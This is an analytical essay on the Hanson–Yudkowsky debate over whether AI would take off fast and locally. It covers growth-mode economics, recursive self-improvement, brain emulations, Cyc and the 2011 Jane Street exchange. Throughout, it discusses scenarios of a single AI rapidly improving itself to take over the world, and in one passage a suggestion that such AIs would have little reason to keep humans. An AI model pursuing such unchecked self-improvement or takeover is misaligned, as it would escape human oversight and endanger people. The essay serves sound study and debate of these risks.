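# The Hanson–Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate

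## The question, and Hanson's case from economic history (June to November 2008)

The Hanson–Yudkowsky AI-Foom debate is about how advanced artificial intelligence would arrive. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, disagreed over whether one AI project could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world, or whether many competitors would advance more or less together. Most of the exchange took place in November and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog where Hanson had written since November 2006 and Yudkowsky also posted. MIRI later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

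The underlying idea appears in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument doesn't specify how long each step takes, or how much further ability a mind gains by using its present ability to improve itself, which Yudkowsky later called the returns on cognitive reinvestment. If each gain leads to only a much smaller one, progress levels off. The argument also leaves open whether one machine goes through the whole series alone or thousands of machines in rival firms go through it together.

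Yudkowsky wrote on 1 December 2008 that AI development would probably at some point bring "a fast, local increase in capability", which he called "foom". By "fast" he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The AI would end up "way the hell smarter than anything else around" and could soon deliver technology that would take humans decades, probably including machinery that builds things molecule by molecule. The increase would come from recursive self-improvement, in which the AI improves the algorithms it thinks with and each gain helps to produce the next.

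An AI takeoff could be fast without being local. In a local takeoff, one project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world. In a global takeoff, many projects and the economy around them speed up together, perhaps very quickly. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics attacked "fast" while Hanson attacked "local", which is about right. In November 2008 Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would jump without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. But they agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, and that some people should already be working out how to make it "friendly", meaning roughly that its goals are good for humans. Hanson's forecast for the speed of world economic growth was also more extreme than almost anyone else's.

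### Growth modes

Hanson set out that forecast in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in June 2008. He divided economic history into a few growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. Within a mode, even famous inventions such as writing or computers barely change the rate, because most progress comes from many small improvements by the people who build and use things. Very rarely, an innovation does change the rate. Hanson called these events "singularities" and counted the arrival of farming and of industry among them.

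Over about 2 million years of hunting and gathering, the population rose from some 10,000 protohumans to 4 million people. This 400-fold increase took between eight and nine doublings, or one about every 230,000 years, which Hanson rounded to a quarter of a million. Farming populations then doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. The industrial economy doubles about every 15 years, 60 times as fast as farming.

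If the next jump is about as large as the last two, the doubling time would fall from 15 years to three months (dividing by 60) or about three weeks (dividing by 250). Hanson's published range for the next doubling time was shorter, "a week to a month". The difference probably goes back to an older paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), in which Hanson fitted three modes to 54 estimates of world output and got an underlying doubling time for industry of 6.3 years. On this reading, the observed 15 years reflects a world still partway through a slow changeover from farming. Dividing 6.3 years by the same two numbers gives roughly one to five weeks, which fits the published range. The paper's own projections, which used the fitted size of each past jump, ran from 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

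Hanson counted nine doublings in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era, so by that measure the next transition was overdue. Animal brains doubled in size sixteen times before humans appeared, and a comparison with that longer run put the transition at around 2075.

Hanson ran one sensible test, refitting the model to data that stopped at 1900. The doubling time for industry barely moved, at 6.4 years, but the model then predicted 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, when the actual figure was 37-fold. The estimated rates therefore look more reliable than the dates. A bigger problem is that the forecast extrapolates from two jumps, or three if brains are included. Hanson acknowledged the uncertainty, telling Yudkowsky that he saw a probability of between a quarter and a half that the pattern would not continue. When the magazine article opened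 with "I expect", he pointed out on the blog that the last draft had said only that such a break "may" follow.

The growth curve is evidence only about speed. World output could double every two weeks whether one project or a million firms produced it. Hanson needed a separate argument for locality, which he gave in two blog posts that same June.

Hanson's *History of Transition Inequality* (2008) compares how far the pioneers of each mode displaced everyone else, and the advantage of going first seems to shrink each time. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely. Early farmers displaced fewer people. In Europe, Africa and Bali, the invading farmers supplied only about 20 to 50% of the later population, because the locals learned to farm in time. Western Europe, which started the industrial revolution, held about 18% of the world's people in 1500, and Hanson doubted that more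 than half of the people now alive descend from them.

A day later, Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) offered three explanations. Each doubling of the economy now spans fewer generations, so a leader has less time to outbreed the others before they catch up. People have also become better at sharing information, so new insights can spread by imitation, whereas they used to spread only when the people who had them replaced everyone else. And economies have become interdependent over larger areas, so it is harder for a small group to displace its neighbors. Britain gained little on the rest of Western Europe, though Western Europe gained a good deal on outsiders. Hanson therefore concluded that the next transition should bring moderate inequality and "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

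This argument is weaker than the one from growth rates. Counting descendants misses most of what people fear in a takeover, and one reader of *History of Transition Inequality* objected at once that the inequality that matters is inequality of power. Hanson granted that Western Europe had gained more in output than in offspring. The explanation from generation times could even reverse for software, which can copy itself in minutes, and Hanson admitted that it was sensitive to such changes. A commenter on *Outside View of Singularity* challenged the explanation from shared information. Neighbors can watch a farmer farm, but a company that keeps its AI's code on its own server gives others very little to copy.

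### Why emulations, and what Shulman objected

Hanson used shares of income to judge which technologies could start a new growth mode. An improvement confined to one sector couldn't, he argued, because each sector is a small part of the economy. Even radical nanotechnology would mostly cut the capital costs of manufacturing, which made up less than 10% of US output. But wages take about two thirds of all income in rich countries, so a machine that could replace most human workers would change the growth rate of the whole economy. Factories could turn out these workers far faster than parents can raise human ones, and at a cost that falls as fast as the price of computing.

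Hanson thought the most likely such machine was a whole brain emulation, or "em", a scanned human brain run as software. Building one would not require understanding the mind. Engineers would record the type and position of every part of every neuron, model how each part turns inputs into outputs, and run the result. Extrapolating trends, Hanson guessed that this would take two to six decades. He thought emulations would probably arrive before hand-coded AI, because progress on hand-coded AI had been slow and most veteran AI researchers thought success was many decades off. Later events did not bear out this expectation. Yudkowsky expected hand-coded AI to come first, though Hanson considered this one of their smaller differences.

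Hanson pictured a race that dozens of groups join once an attempt with a 1% chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. The winner is unlikely to be much more than a year ahead. It starts selling ems as soon as they cost less than human workers, and rivals learn from leaks. Nobody takes over, though the winner's owners may make trillions and its home country may come to dominate the world as Britain once did.

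Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, thought that this skipped the dangerous moment. Once an em costs less to run than an engineer's salary, the leading project can staff its own research with copies of its best engineers. Shulman put the feedback in one line:

ds/dt = h · e(s)

Here s is the stock of knowledge, in researcher-years already spent on em design, h is the project's hardware, and e is the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run, which rises with s. If e rises in exact proportion to s, knowledge doubles at a steady rate, and ten times the hardware makes each doubling ten times shorter. If e rises more slowly than that, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if it rises faster, each takes less time. Shulman argued that steady doubling needs a very particular relation between e and s, and that a government could suddenly disrupt it by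 giving the project a large share of the nation's server farms. Millions of copies would then take over design work on which a few thousand humans had been making good progress.

Hanson called this "a basic economic confusion", because a project that puts an em to work on its own research gives up the rent the em would have earned elsewhere, so its in-house labor isn't cheap. He added that rivals with money can invest in research too. Yudkowsky replied that whoever has the cheapest ems gets the cheapest research done. Shulman added that a leader who sells early gives up a monopoly, since buyers may steal the design.

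Hanson's economic argument holds if rivals can hire ems of the same quality. In Shulman's scenario, the leading project has not yet offered its ems for hire. They therefore disagree about how long a project would withhold a product worth trillions, and Hanson thought the revenue would be too tempting to forgo for long. Yudkowsky observed that many software companies keep their code private and sell services, which suggests a middle case in which the design stays secret but competitors can still hire the labor.

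Shulman also had a political worry. A project could scan only people loyal to it, copy them by the million, and test the copies for loyalty, which would make a cartel more cohesive than any in history. Hanson doubted this because twins fight, ideologues split into factions, and a company seeking profit would choose people to copy for their earning power. That is a fair reply about companies, but it does little to answer Shulman's other example, a national project run like the Manhattan Project.

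### UberTool and Engelbart

Some days before the exchange on ems, Hanson had approached locality through a hypothetical company, UberTool, whose tools are useful for improving one another. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself and repeat the process until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He noted that tools have always helped to make better tools, but that at most three such bursts of mutual improvement in human history had noticeably changed the growth rate of the world economy.

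The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking, and he then led a skilled team that did so for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had picked the most powerful invention of the century, understood early where it was going, and set his team to improving its own tools. By the early 1970s most of the funding was gone and the team had dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at making tools. Hanson argued that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should be a reasonable worry if UberTool wasn't.

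It's a good question, but Engelbart's case is an imperfect comparison. Engelbart, as Hanson acknowledged, never suggested that the team might take over the world, and Yudkowsky pointed out that a scientist sharing a mouse with fellow scientists is unlike an AI project guarding its lead from rivals with different values. More importantly, the mouse didn't change its users' brains. A mind's abilities depend partly on its architecture (its basic design and algorithms) and partly on its content (the knowledge and detailed know-how it has built up). Engelbart's tools helped people handle content, whereas Yudkowsky, who found the comparison "flabbergasting", was talking about a machine that rewrites its architecture.

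### What decides a leader's margin

Hanson then asked more generally what determines how far the best firm beats the others when several compete to make the next version of a product. He listed fifteen factors, and most of the later argument depends on three of them.

- Information leaks. The more competitors can learn about the leader's work, the more they copy it and the smaller its lead.
- Shared standards. Firms whose designs have a lot in common can make better use of whatever leaks.
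- Lumpy design. If quality depends on a few crucial choices, one firm can get them right and leap ahead. If it depends on thousands of small ones, luck averages out.

Hanson also explained the historical pattern by how easily innovations leaked to others. Humans left chimpanzees far behind because a better brain can't leak from one species to another, whereas farming and factories could spread by imitation.

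Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added some. The important addition was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work or a change in its structure. Yudkowsky used recursivity and the way early wins compound to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson wasn't sure what "recursivity" meant, and didn't see why AIs should compound their wins any more than human teams with tools do.

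### The dispute over method

By this point the two were arguing about how anyone could know such things. Yudkowsky granted that forecasts from similar past cases, the "outside view", beat detailed planning when the cases really are alike. But he argued that for something new in kind, people can't agree on which cases count as similar. A later post, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, calls this problem "reference class tennis". One blogger files the Singularity under beliefs in a coming new world, which have supposedly never come true, Hanson files it under changes of growth mode, and the two classes yield opposite forecasts. Yudkowsky thought this left only the "weak inside view", which means looking at the causes at work and drawing only loose conclusions, and only where the evidence strongly favors one side. The standard example was Moore's Law, the steady doubling of computing power.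 Human engineers produced that trend while thinking at the speed of human neurons. If better-designed minds running a million times faster replaced them, the trend ought to break upward, however long it has held.

Hanson rejected the choice between shallow analogy and deep cause. People understand anything through abstractions that keep some features and drop the rest. A hammer's weight matters when someone carries it and its conductivity matters in a thunderstorm, but neither feature is deeper than the other. He judged an abstraction by whether it had proved useful for the purpose at hand. Thousands of researchers had spent decades testing the abstractions used in the economics of growth, whereas Yudkowsky had devised his own, and nobody had yet tested them on a range of other events.

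Yudkowsky answered that someone still has to decide which events belong in the same category. Grouping brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI together nearly assumes the conclusion, he argued, and the only event he would compare with self-improving AI in size was the origin of life. Yudkowsky seems to have the stronger argument here, at least as a criticism. Economists tested their growth models on economies in which the innovators were always human, and the dispute is about whether those models would still hold if the innovators changed.

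But the Moore's Law argument is also incomplete, because it gives no reason to think that the fast minds would all belong to one project. It is a reason to expect faster progress, and Hanson already expected an economy that doubles every few weeks. On 18 November he asked for the analysis that led Yudkowsky to "a single machine suddenly able to take over the world".

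## Yudkowsky's argument for a fast and local takeoff, and Hanson's replies (November and December 2008)

In *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky had given no figures for the speed-up he predicted and hadn't committed to any particular curve. He published the analysis Hanson wanted in pieces, with a first sketch in June 2008 and the main posts between 24 November and 11 December.

### Closing the loop

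The argument starts from what Yudkowsky called optimization, the work of finding rare good designs among a vast number of bad ones. Natural selection and human engineers both do this. For nearly all of history, though, the products have left the designer unchanged. Evolution produced cats, which are far more complicated than the process of mutation and selection that made them, but cats don't alter how selection works. People built science and industry with the same kind of brain that the first farmers had. Yudkowsky allowed a few exceptions. Sex changed how natural selection operates, and writing and science changed how people think. He wrote that everything went faster after such changes. But even science only gives a brain instructions and doesn't rewire it.

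An AI that can rewrite its own algorithms removes this separation. Suppose its programmers ask it to find a better way to store and retrieve memories. This is an ordinary engineering problem, except that the AI's own memory uses the old method, so the AI can install the solution in itself and work on the next problem with a better memory.

Yudkowsky expressed the change by turning

y = f(t)

into

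dy/dt = f(y)

In the first equation, y = m·t, a worker of fixed ability adds to the total, y, at a constant rate. In the second, dy/dt = m·y, the speed of the work depends on the total so far. Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the payments has received $10 after one year, $20 after two and $30 after three, as in the first equation. An owner who puts every payment into more bonds earns compound interest, as in the second. Buying a single bond raises income only once, so someone who earns $100,000 a year and buys a bond paying $500 a year will earn $100,500 every year after that. Yudkowsky compared what Engelbart had done to buying a few bonds with low payments.

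In a more dramatic example, the researchers are software running on the latest chips, and chip speed doubles with every 18 months of research they experience. The first doubling takes 18 calendar months, the second nine, the third four and a half, and so on. The whole series adds up to three years, when the speed mathematically becomes infinite. The equation is dy/dt = e^y, where y is the working time the researchers have experienced.

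Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic, since physical limits would cut it short and it covers only faster minds, not better ones. He meant it to show the difference between engineers who use computers and engineers who run on them. He guessed that if someone gave Intel's engineers chips from ten years in the future, the 18 months might shrink to 17. Researchers who ran on chips six doublings ahead would work 64 times as fast. Hanson noted that Jed Harris, a chip expert, seemed to disagree with the guess about Intel. Hanson also complained that the model left out things that even the simplest growth models include.

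### Why some loops die out

Yudkowsky used a nuclear reactor to explain why a feedback loop doesn't have to explode. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. The number k is the average number of further splits that each split causes. The reaction halves about every 1,155 generations and dies out if k is 0.9994, but doubles about every 1,156 generations if k is 1.0006. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago reached 1.0006 by pulling a control rod out another twelve inches, and the neutron count then doubled every two minutes. Fermi let the reaction run for 28 minutes, and it grew about 16,000-fold. Yudkowsky expected a similar threshold for AI, depending on how many further improvements each improvement makes possible.

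The self-improving programs of the time had a k below 1. An optimizing compiler translates a program into machine code that runs faster. If a programmer runs the compiler on itself, it becomes faster but still applies the same optimizations, so a second pass achieves nothing. A compiler that normally runs out of time before finishing its search for optimizations does slightly better. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, the extra speed might let the second pass find another 4% and the third 0.8%, but the total never exceeds 25%. Here k is 0.2.

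EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, came closer. It followed rules of thumb, such as investigating extreme cases, and used other rules to rewrite them. It could also apply those rewriting rules to themselves. It designed computer circuits, and it became champion at a war game called Traveller without having played a human before. Then its progress stalled, even though Lenat helped by removing bad rules. Yudkowsky blamed a lack of insight. EURISKO changed its rules blindly or by simple recipes, whereas a person who understands why an idea works can skip most of the search. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky hadn't shown what was wrong with Lenat's different explanation, which had led Lenat to start Cyc, a huge hand-built store of common-sense knowledge.

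### Flatline or blow up

Yudkowsky concluded from this that recursive growth should "either flatline or blow up". He argued that a gradual takeoff would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, and compared getting it to flying through a keyhole.

That conclusion is too strong. One illustration is the equation dy/dt = y^p, where y is the AI's ability, which starts at 1, and p measures how much that ability helps the AI gain more.

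| p | y at t = 10 | Long-run behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 | Keeps growing, by a shrinking percentage |
| 0.9 | 1,024 | Keeps growing, by a shrinking percentage |
| 1 | about 22,000 | Grows by a constant percentage |
| 1.1 | infinite | Blows up at t = 10 |
| 2 | infinite | Blows up at t = 1 |

Every value of p from 0 to 1 gives growth that neither stops nor explodes, which is a wide range rather than a keyhole. Only growth at a constant percentage rate needs one exact value. The loop still makes a large difference at p = 0.5, since the same function without feedback, √t, reaches only about 3.2 by t = 10. Yudkowsky conceded more than he had to when he told Hanson that sublinear returns would make the recursive version slower than the original, because in this example it is faster and still doesn't explode.

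The equation also doesn't specify whether one unit of t is an hour or a decade. Similarly, the threshold in a reactor determines whether neutron output grows, but the speed of growth depends on how long each generation takes. Fermi's pile doubled its output every two minutes at k = 1.0006, but Yudkowsky pointed out in another post that plutonium can double its output in a tenth of a second at the same k.

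In a separate argument, Yudkowsky thought a takeoff was unlikely to take between a week and a century, because nothing about a computer ties it to the timescales that humans find natural. A 2 GHz processor performs about 10^15 sequential operations in a week and about 10^19 in a century. An AI that needed more than a century wouldn't matter, since a faster one would overtake it. The argument assumes that possible durations are spread evenly over an enormous range, from far less than a second to the age of the universe. But human programmers, factories and experiments would be involved, at least at first, and they run on human timescales. Yudkowsky himself called this version of the argument "pretty naive".

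Hanson compared the approach to a start-up's sales forecast. The founders try many models of demand, and nearly all of them predict either very slow or very fast growth. They conclude that even a 0.1% chance of very fast growth justifies the investment. Hanson said investors are right to be skeptical, because hardly any million-dollar investments return billions, however many models allow it. Yudkowsky answered that Microsoft and Google exist, so there is no universal law against such growth. He also thought that many of the diminishing returns in human economies come from bad incentives, regulation and the difficulty of running large organizations, and wouldn't affect a single mind. Hanson replied that diminishing returns have a more basic cause, which is that people make the easiest gains first, and that this would apply to a single mind too.

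### The evidence about returns

Yudkowsky therefore looked to human evolution for evidence of what the returns actually are. Natural selection put roughly constant pressure on the brains of human ancestors. If good brain designs had become much harder to find as brains improved, each step should have taken far longer than the last. But *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Homo habilis*. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of that body size, and it doesn't seem to need a thousand times as many genes as a chimpanzee's. Brains that had more or less stopped changing then produced technology at an accelerating rate. Yudkowsky saw no reason why an AI that understood its own design should get worse returns than natural selection had without any such understanding.

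Hanson asked whether any published research supported this, and said that a fourfold difference in brain size between humans and chimpanzees was far from showing that there were no diminishing returns. The evolutionary record is evidence against a barrier below the human level. But it doesn't give a value for p, because nobody knows how much ability each step added. It also stops at the human level, which is about where the disputed part of a takeoff begins.

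Yudkowsky took the visible flaws in human thinking as evidence that thinking could improve well beyond the human level. He estimated that scientists spend so much of their time chasing false leads and clinging to silly ideas that correcting this would speed up the mental part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that someone can see that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car. His reply seems right, because the flaws show that there is room for improvement but not how much work the improvement would take.

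Hanson had also tested the theory against history, in a reply to the June sketch. He reasoned that if changes to the optimizing process itself matter most, the biggest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next biggest with cells, sex, writing and science. The fossil record shows five dramatic events between 3.8 and 0.6 billion years ago, and perhaps two of them, the first cells and the arrival of sex, are on that list. The theory fits the more recent, better data less well. The arrival of humans, farming and industry raised growth rates by similar factors, but under the theory the arrival of humans should have raised them by far the most. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help farmers much. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial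 revolution. Hanson guessed that the real cause of industry was a network of specialists, which only a large and dense enough economy could support.

Yudkowsky was surprised that anyone would derive such predictions from his theory. He said he would look at how quickly new adaptations replace old ones, because growth in population or output was the wrong thing to measure. For example, a new kind of wolf might hunt 20% better while using 10% more energy, and the result could be fewer wolves. Farming had not occurred to him as a major innovation, and it mattered to him mainly because it led to cities, specialists and writing.

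Hanson then asked why anyone should worry that a future change of this kind would cause a speed-up if past ones weren't clearly connected to speed-ups. Yudkowsky never gave a good answer. He may well be right that population is a poor measure of progress in design. But if history can't test his theory, it can't support it either, and the case for a fast takeoff depends on the mechanism alone.

### Would the gains stay in one place?

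On 3 December, Yudkowsky took up whether the takeoff would be local, which the points above don't settle. He thought Hanson imagined many specialized AIs, each as good as a human in its own field, that would grow together by trading knowledge and skills.

Yudkowsky doubted that such specialists could exist. He argued that human abilities depend on many parts of the brain working together, so a machine that could do biology research as a person does would need most of a general mind and could learn other jobs too. He compared a machine that could do only biology research to an economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs.

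He also thought AIs would struggle to trade what they had learned. If two AIs see an apple for the first time, each forms its own internal concept of it, and neither can simply copy the other's, even if they run the same code. AIs of different designs would have much more trouble. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody in 2008 bought ready-made knowledge to plug into a new AI program. Chess programmers could get databases of games, but each program had to do its own learning from them. Cheaper computing would strengthen this habit by making it less expensive to relearn from raw data.

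Improvements to code would be even harder to share. An AI that could take an improvement made for a different design, understand what it was for and adapt it to itself would already be able to do AI research, and Yudkowsky thought such an AI could start a takeoff by itself. So before the takeoff the AIs would be too crude to share improvements, and by the time they could, one might already be far ahead.

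Hanson answered three days later that new technologies nearly always begin in a confusing variety of forms and then converge. Early inventors built steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. Once people learn what works, they settle on standards, and firms that keep odd designs fall behind. Hanson found it natural that visionaries at AI conferences had incompatible plans, but said that commercial software companies try much harder to match standards and share sources. He thought a useful AI would need a great deal of accumulated knowledge, and that a group starting from scratch would rarely beat groups that pooled their knowledge.

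Hanson and Yudkowsky were describing different stages of an industry, and both descriptions are plausible. Hanson's forecast requires AI systems to converge on shared standards before the takeoff, since standards that take decades to form would come too late to affect a jump that takes weeks. Yudkowsky's argument has a larger gap, because gains can also spread through people. Researchers publish, change jobs and copy a rival's method once they hear that it works, and none of this requires two AIs to share an internal language. Yudkowsky acknowledged that minds could trade abstract insights more easily than code, but added that only a few algorithms ever came into general use.

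Yudkowsky also had a fallback argument that didn't depend on a local takeoff. Even if AIs shared all their improvements with one another, he argued, they couldn't install them in human brains. Humans would become like a country that can't adopt any new technology, and the AIs would have little reason to keep them. Hanson replied that AIs would need laws and property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans would put those institutions at risk.

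### Closing statements and probabilities

On 7 December, as he began to wrap up, Hanson accepted that the AI industry as a whole might grow very quickly. But he couldn't see one project leaving the others far behind unless AI depended on a long series of powerful insights into the basic design of minds, and one team could find them in quick succession. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it by about a million, which he considered nowhere near enough to take over the world. In the AI research he had looked at, he found a few old design ideas rearranged again and again.

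Three days later Hanson wrote that there was "just not much there" at the core of Yudkowsky's case. He estimated that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude to go from insignificance to world domination. To do that in a week, it would have to double about every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky disputed the figure. He expected programmers to spend some years bringing the AI to the critical point, after which it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had advanced nanotechnology, and by more afterwards. Their figures differ partly because Hanson was measuring something like total economic output and counted from an AI much weaker than one human.

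On 11 December Yudkowsky listed his positions and said he was leaving out the justifications. He expected that an AI would at some point become able to keep improving itself, probably well before it could write its own textbook on AI, and would then rise to near the limits of its hardware. By default its builders would have only a shallow understanding of it, and its values would drift before they became fixed. But he no longer insisted on speed, and wrote that his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the rest of the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but "hardly unheard-of". A slower takeoff therefore makes locality depend on secrecy, an assumption Yudkowsky had done little to defend.

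Yudkowsky's and Hanson's probabilities were not quite comparable. When a commenter asked about the next century, Yudkowsky put the chance above 70%, which Hanson contrasted with his own earlier figure of under 1%. Hanson described the 70% as the chance of any event by 2108 that would require friendly AI, which could include a takeoff shared among many projects. His own figure covered only a sudden takeover by a single AI. In a comment under *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.*, someone who is evidently Hanson adds that even a 1% risk of that is serious.

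## The Jane Street debate and the 2013 book (2011 to 2013)

In December 2008, Hanson had allowed for one route to a local takeoff, in which AI depends on a series of powerful insights into the design of minds and one team finds them in quick succession. Two and a half years later, he and Yudkowsky debated in person whether such insights exist, before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. The transcript in Hanson and Yudkowsky is dated 29 June 2011. The LessWrong wiki's page on Hanson and Yudkowsky gives the date as "Wednesday June 30", but that Wednesday was the 29th.

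The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion will quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than first movers did in the farming and industrial revolutions. Yudkowsky spoke for it and Hanson against. The motion was mainly about locality, and Hanson told the audience he accepted that the whole world economy might speed up a great deal.

Before the debate, 45 people voted for Yudkowsky's side and 40 for Hanson's. Afterwards, 32 voted for Yudkowsky's side and 33 for Hanson's, so Hanson came out ahead because he lost fewer votes. The moderator called the tally "highly unscientific" and said that many more people were now undecided. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), Hanson put his win in quotation marks. He had also gained ground in an earlier debate, and thought his gains probably revealed little about him, since contrarians usually "win" such contests.

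### Architecture against content

Yudkowsky described his scenario with a borrowed phrase, "a brain in a box in a basement". In it, a small team, much like the AI projects of the time, finds some deep new insights, combines them with published ones, and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself.

He guessed that about ten insights were missing, each roughly the size of Judea Pearl's work on reasoning about causes. He based this on comparing what was already explained in an encyclopedia of cognitive science with what wasn't. He said that one insight would definitely not be enough and a hundred was probably too many. He admitted that the estimate came more from his sense of the field than from a calculation.

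He also argued from the size of the human genome. It holds about 750 megabytes, at least 90% of it probably junk, and its 30,000 or so genes have to specify the whole body. He concluded that the design of the brain must be quite compact, simpler than Windows Vista. This is a good reason to think the architecture of a mind could have a short description. But the genome doesn't contain what an adult has learned, and Hanson thought most of the brain's power came from that learning.

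Hanson compared a mind to New York. Anyone can find faults in the city's roads and subways, and a planner could lay out a better city in the desert, but few people would move there. New York is valuable because of its people and the thousands of particular things they do. He argued that a mind is likewise powerful because it holds a vast stock of knowledge, routines and strategies. The machine in the basement would start with almost none of this, and would have to learn faster than the rest of the world combined.

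Yudkowsky offered chimpanzees as a counterexample. They have nearly the same brain areas as humans, and they have some skills that humans lack, such as drawing ants out of a nest with a branch. Yet this extra content doesn't make up for the difference in architecture in any branch of science. Hanson replied that humans won by accumulating culture. He argued that culture brings only small benefits until a species has enough of it, then large ones, and that chimpanzees couldn't copy humans well enough to share in them. He also thought that chimpanzees fail at simple human jobs mostly because they won't take orders. When Yudkowsky asked whether domesticated chimpanzees would make good scientists, Hanson said only that laboratories have many jobs that don't need much intelligence.

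That last answer doesn't address the question. Hanson's point about culture is better, although a species needs a brain that can absorb culture before it can accumulate any. The chimpanzee case shows that a change in architecture can make much new content possible, but not that another change of that size is available above the human level, which Yudkowsky needed to show.

Hanson argued that a machine that knows almost nothing could beat everyone else only if many powerful improvements in architecture remained to be found. Yudkowsky answered that "one or two" might be enough, and gave speed as an example. A mind running a million times as fast as a human brain would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. The "one or two" seems to be separate from his estimate that people still had to understand ten things before they could build such a mind at all.

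Hanson replied that rival teams have fast computers in their basements too. In his post a few days later, he argued that speed and editable code didn't count as relevant insights, because every competing team would have them. But rivals can use those advantages only once they have a working AI of their own, so the size of the first team's lead depends on how long the others take to catch up.

The number of insights matters because it affects how easily others catch up. Hanson asked the audience to imagine a team and its rivals each having thirty insights the other lacks. The team's overall lead would be small, and insights would leak in both directions. If only one insight matters, one team may well have it alone for a while. Hanson thought leaks are normal in every industry. He said software companies settle in Silicon Valley, knowing their secrets will get out, because they also benefit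 from everyone else's leaks. Yudkowsky thought organizations can keep secrets if they devote resources to it, and gave the US National Security Agency as an example.

Hanson conceded one scenario that came close to Yudkowsky's. A brain emulation doesn't work at all until it is right, and then it works as well as a person. If computing is already cheap when the last missing piece arrives, the first team to succeed could run a huge number of copies at once. The worst case would be if the last piece were the model of how brain cells behave, because its arrival would be hard to predict. If scanning came last, a large consortium would probably form to pay for the scan. Hanson thought it more likely that computing would still be expensive when everything else was ready. He accepted that a sharp threshold could make a takeoff local, but doubted that hand-coded AI had one.

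### Cyc

Cyc, the knowledge base that Lenat began after EURISKO, was the most ambitious attempt to build a mind out of content. Lenat had concluded that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. He planned to enter knowledge by hand until the system knew enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself.

Hanson praised Cyc in December 2008 for its "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration". He wrote that if knowledge was anywhere near as important as Lenat believed, people making a serious attempt at AI should want to import Cyc's knowledge. He added that a takeoff driven by better architecture was less plausible if architecture was overrated.

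Yudkowsky thought that Cyc contained almost no knowledge. He proposed replacing all the English names in a program with random strings and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before. Cyc might still be able to count and check some simple sets of axioms for consistency. Hanson objected that the same treatment would leave a person unable to hold a conversation. That's true, but the person could still recognize a cat or cook dinner, and Cyc had no such connection to the world.

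At Jane Street, Yudkowsky called Cyc "an iota of evidence" against Hanson's view, since Lenat had put in the knowledge and no takeoff had followed. Hanson answered that nobody had known how much knowledge would be enough. In his post that week he conceded that Cyc "still doesn't learn fast" and wrote that Lenat might have collected too little content, collected the wrong content, or put it in the wrong format. This gave up much of his case for Cyc but kept the principle behind it. Cyc's record does count against entering facts by hand, though it is weak evidence about content that a machine acquires in some other way. But Hanson hadn't said how much content would be enough, so it was hard to see what result would have counted against his view.

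### Hardware and algorithms

If AI is held back mainly by a lack of ideas, it may need very little computing power. In the 2008 exchange, Yudkowsky guessed that a 1996 desktop computer might be able to run a human-level mind. Hanson took almost the opposite view in 2011, writing that most successes in AI come when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power, and that the big recent ones had come from combining many small contributions. His example was Watson, the IBM system that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that February. He thought new architecture deserved only a little of the credit.

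Yudkowsky used computer chess as evidence for the other side. Deep Blue was rated about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion floating-point operations per second. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, was rated about 3,200 on an ordinary processor running at 2.4 billion. The comparison exaggerates the gain from software, because Deep Blue's operation count leaves out the special chess chips that did much of its searching. Yudkowsky also noted that chess programs improved especially fast once programmers began to publish their code. This supports his view that algorithms matter, but also Hanson's position on locality, since the improvement came from sharing.

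Yudkowsky also tried to estimate how much computing power an AI would need to compete with humanity. Seven billion brains, each with 100 billion neurons and 1,000 synapses per neuron firing about 100 times a second, perform roughly 10^26 operations per second. He thought the useful figure was far lower, because most people aren't scientists, each scientist spends years learning what others already know, and people can pass on ideas only through slow channels such as speech. He therefore suspected that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to compete.

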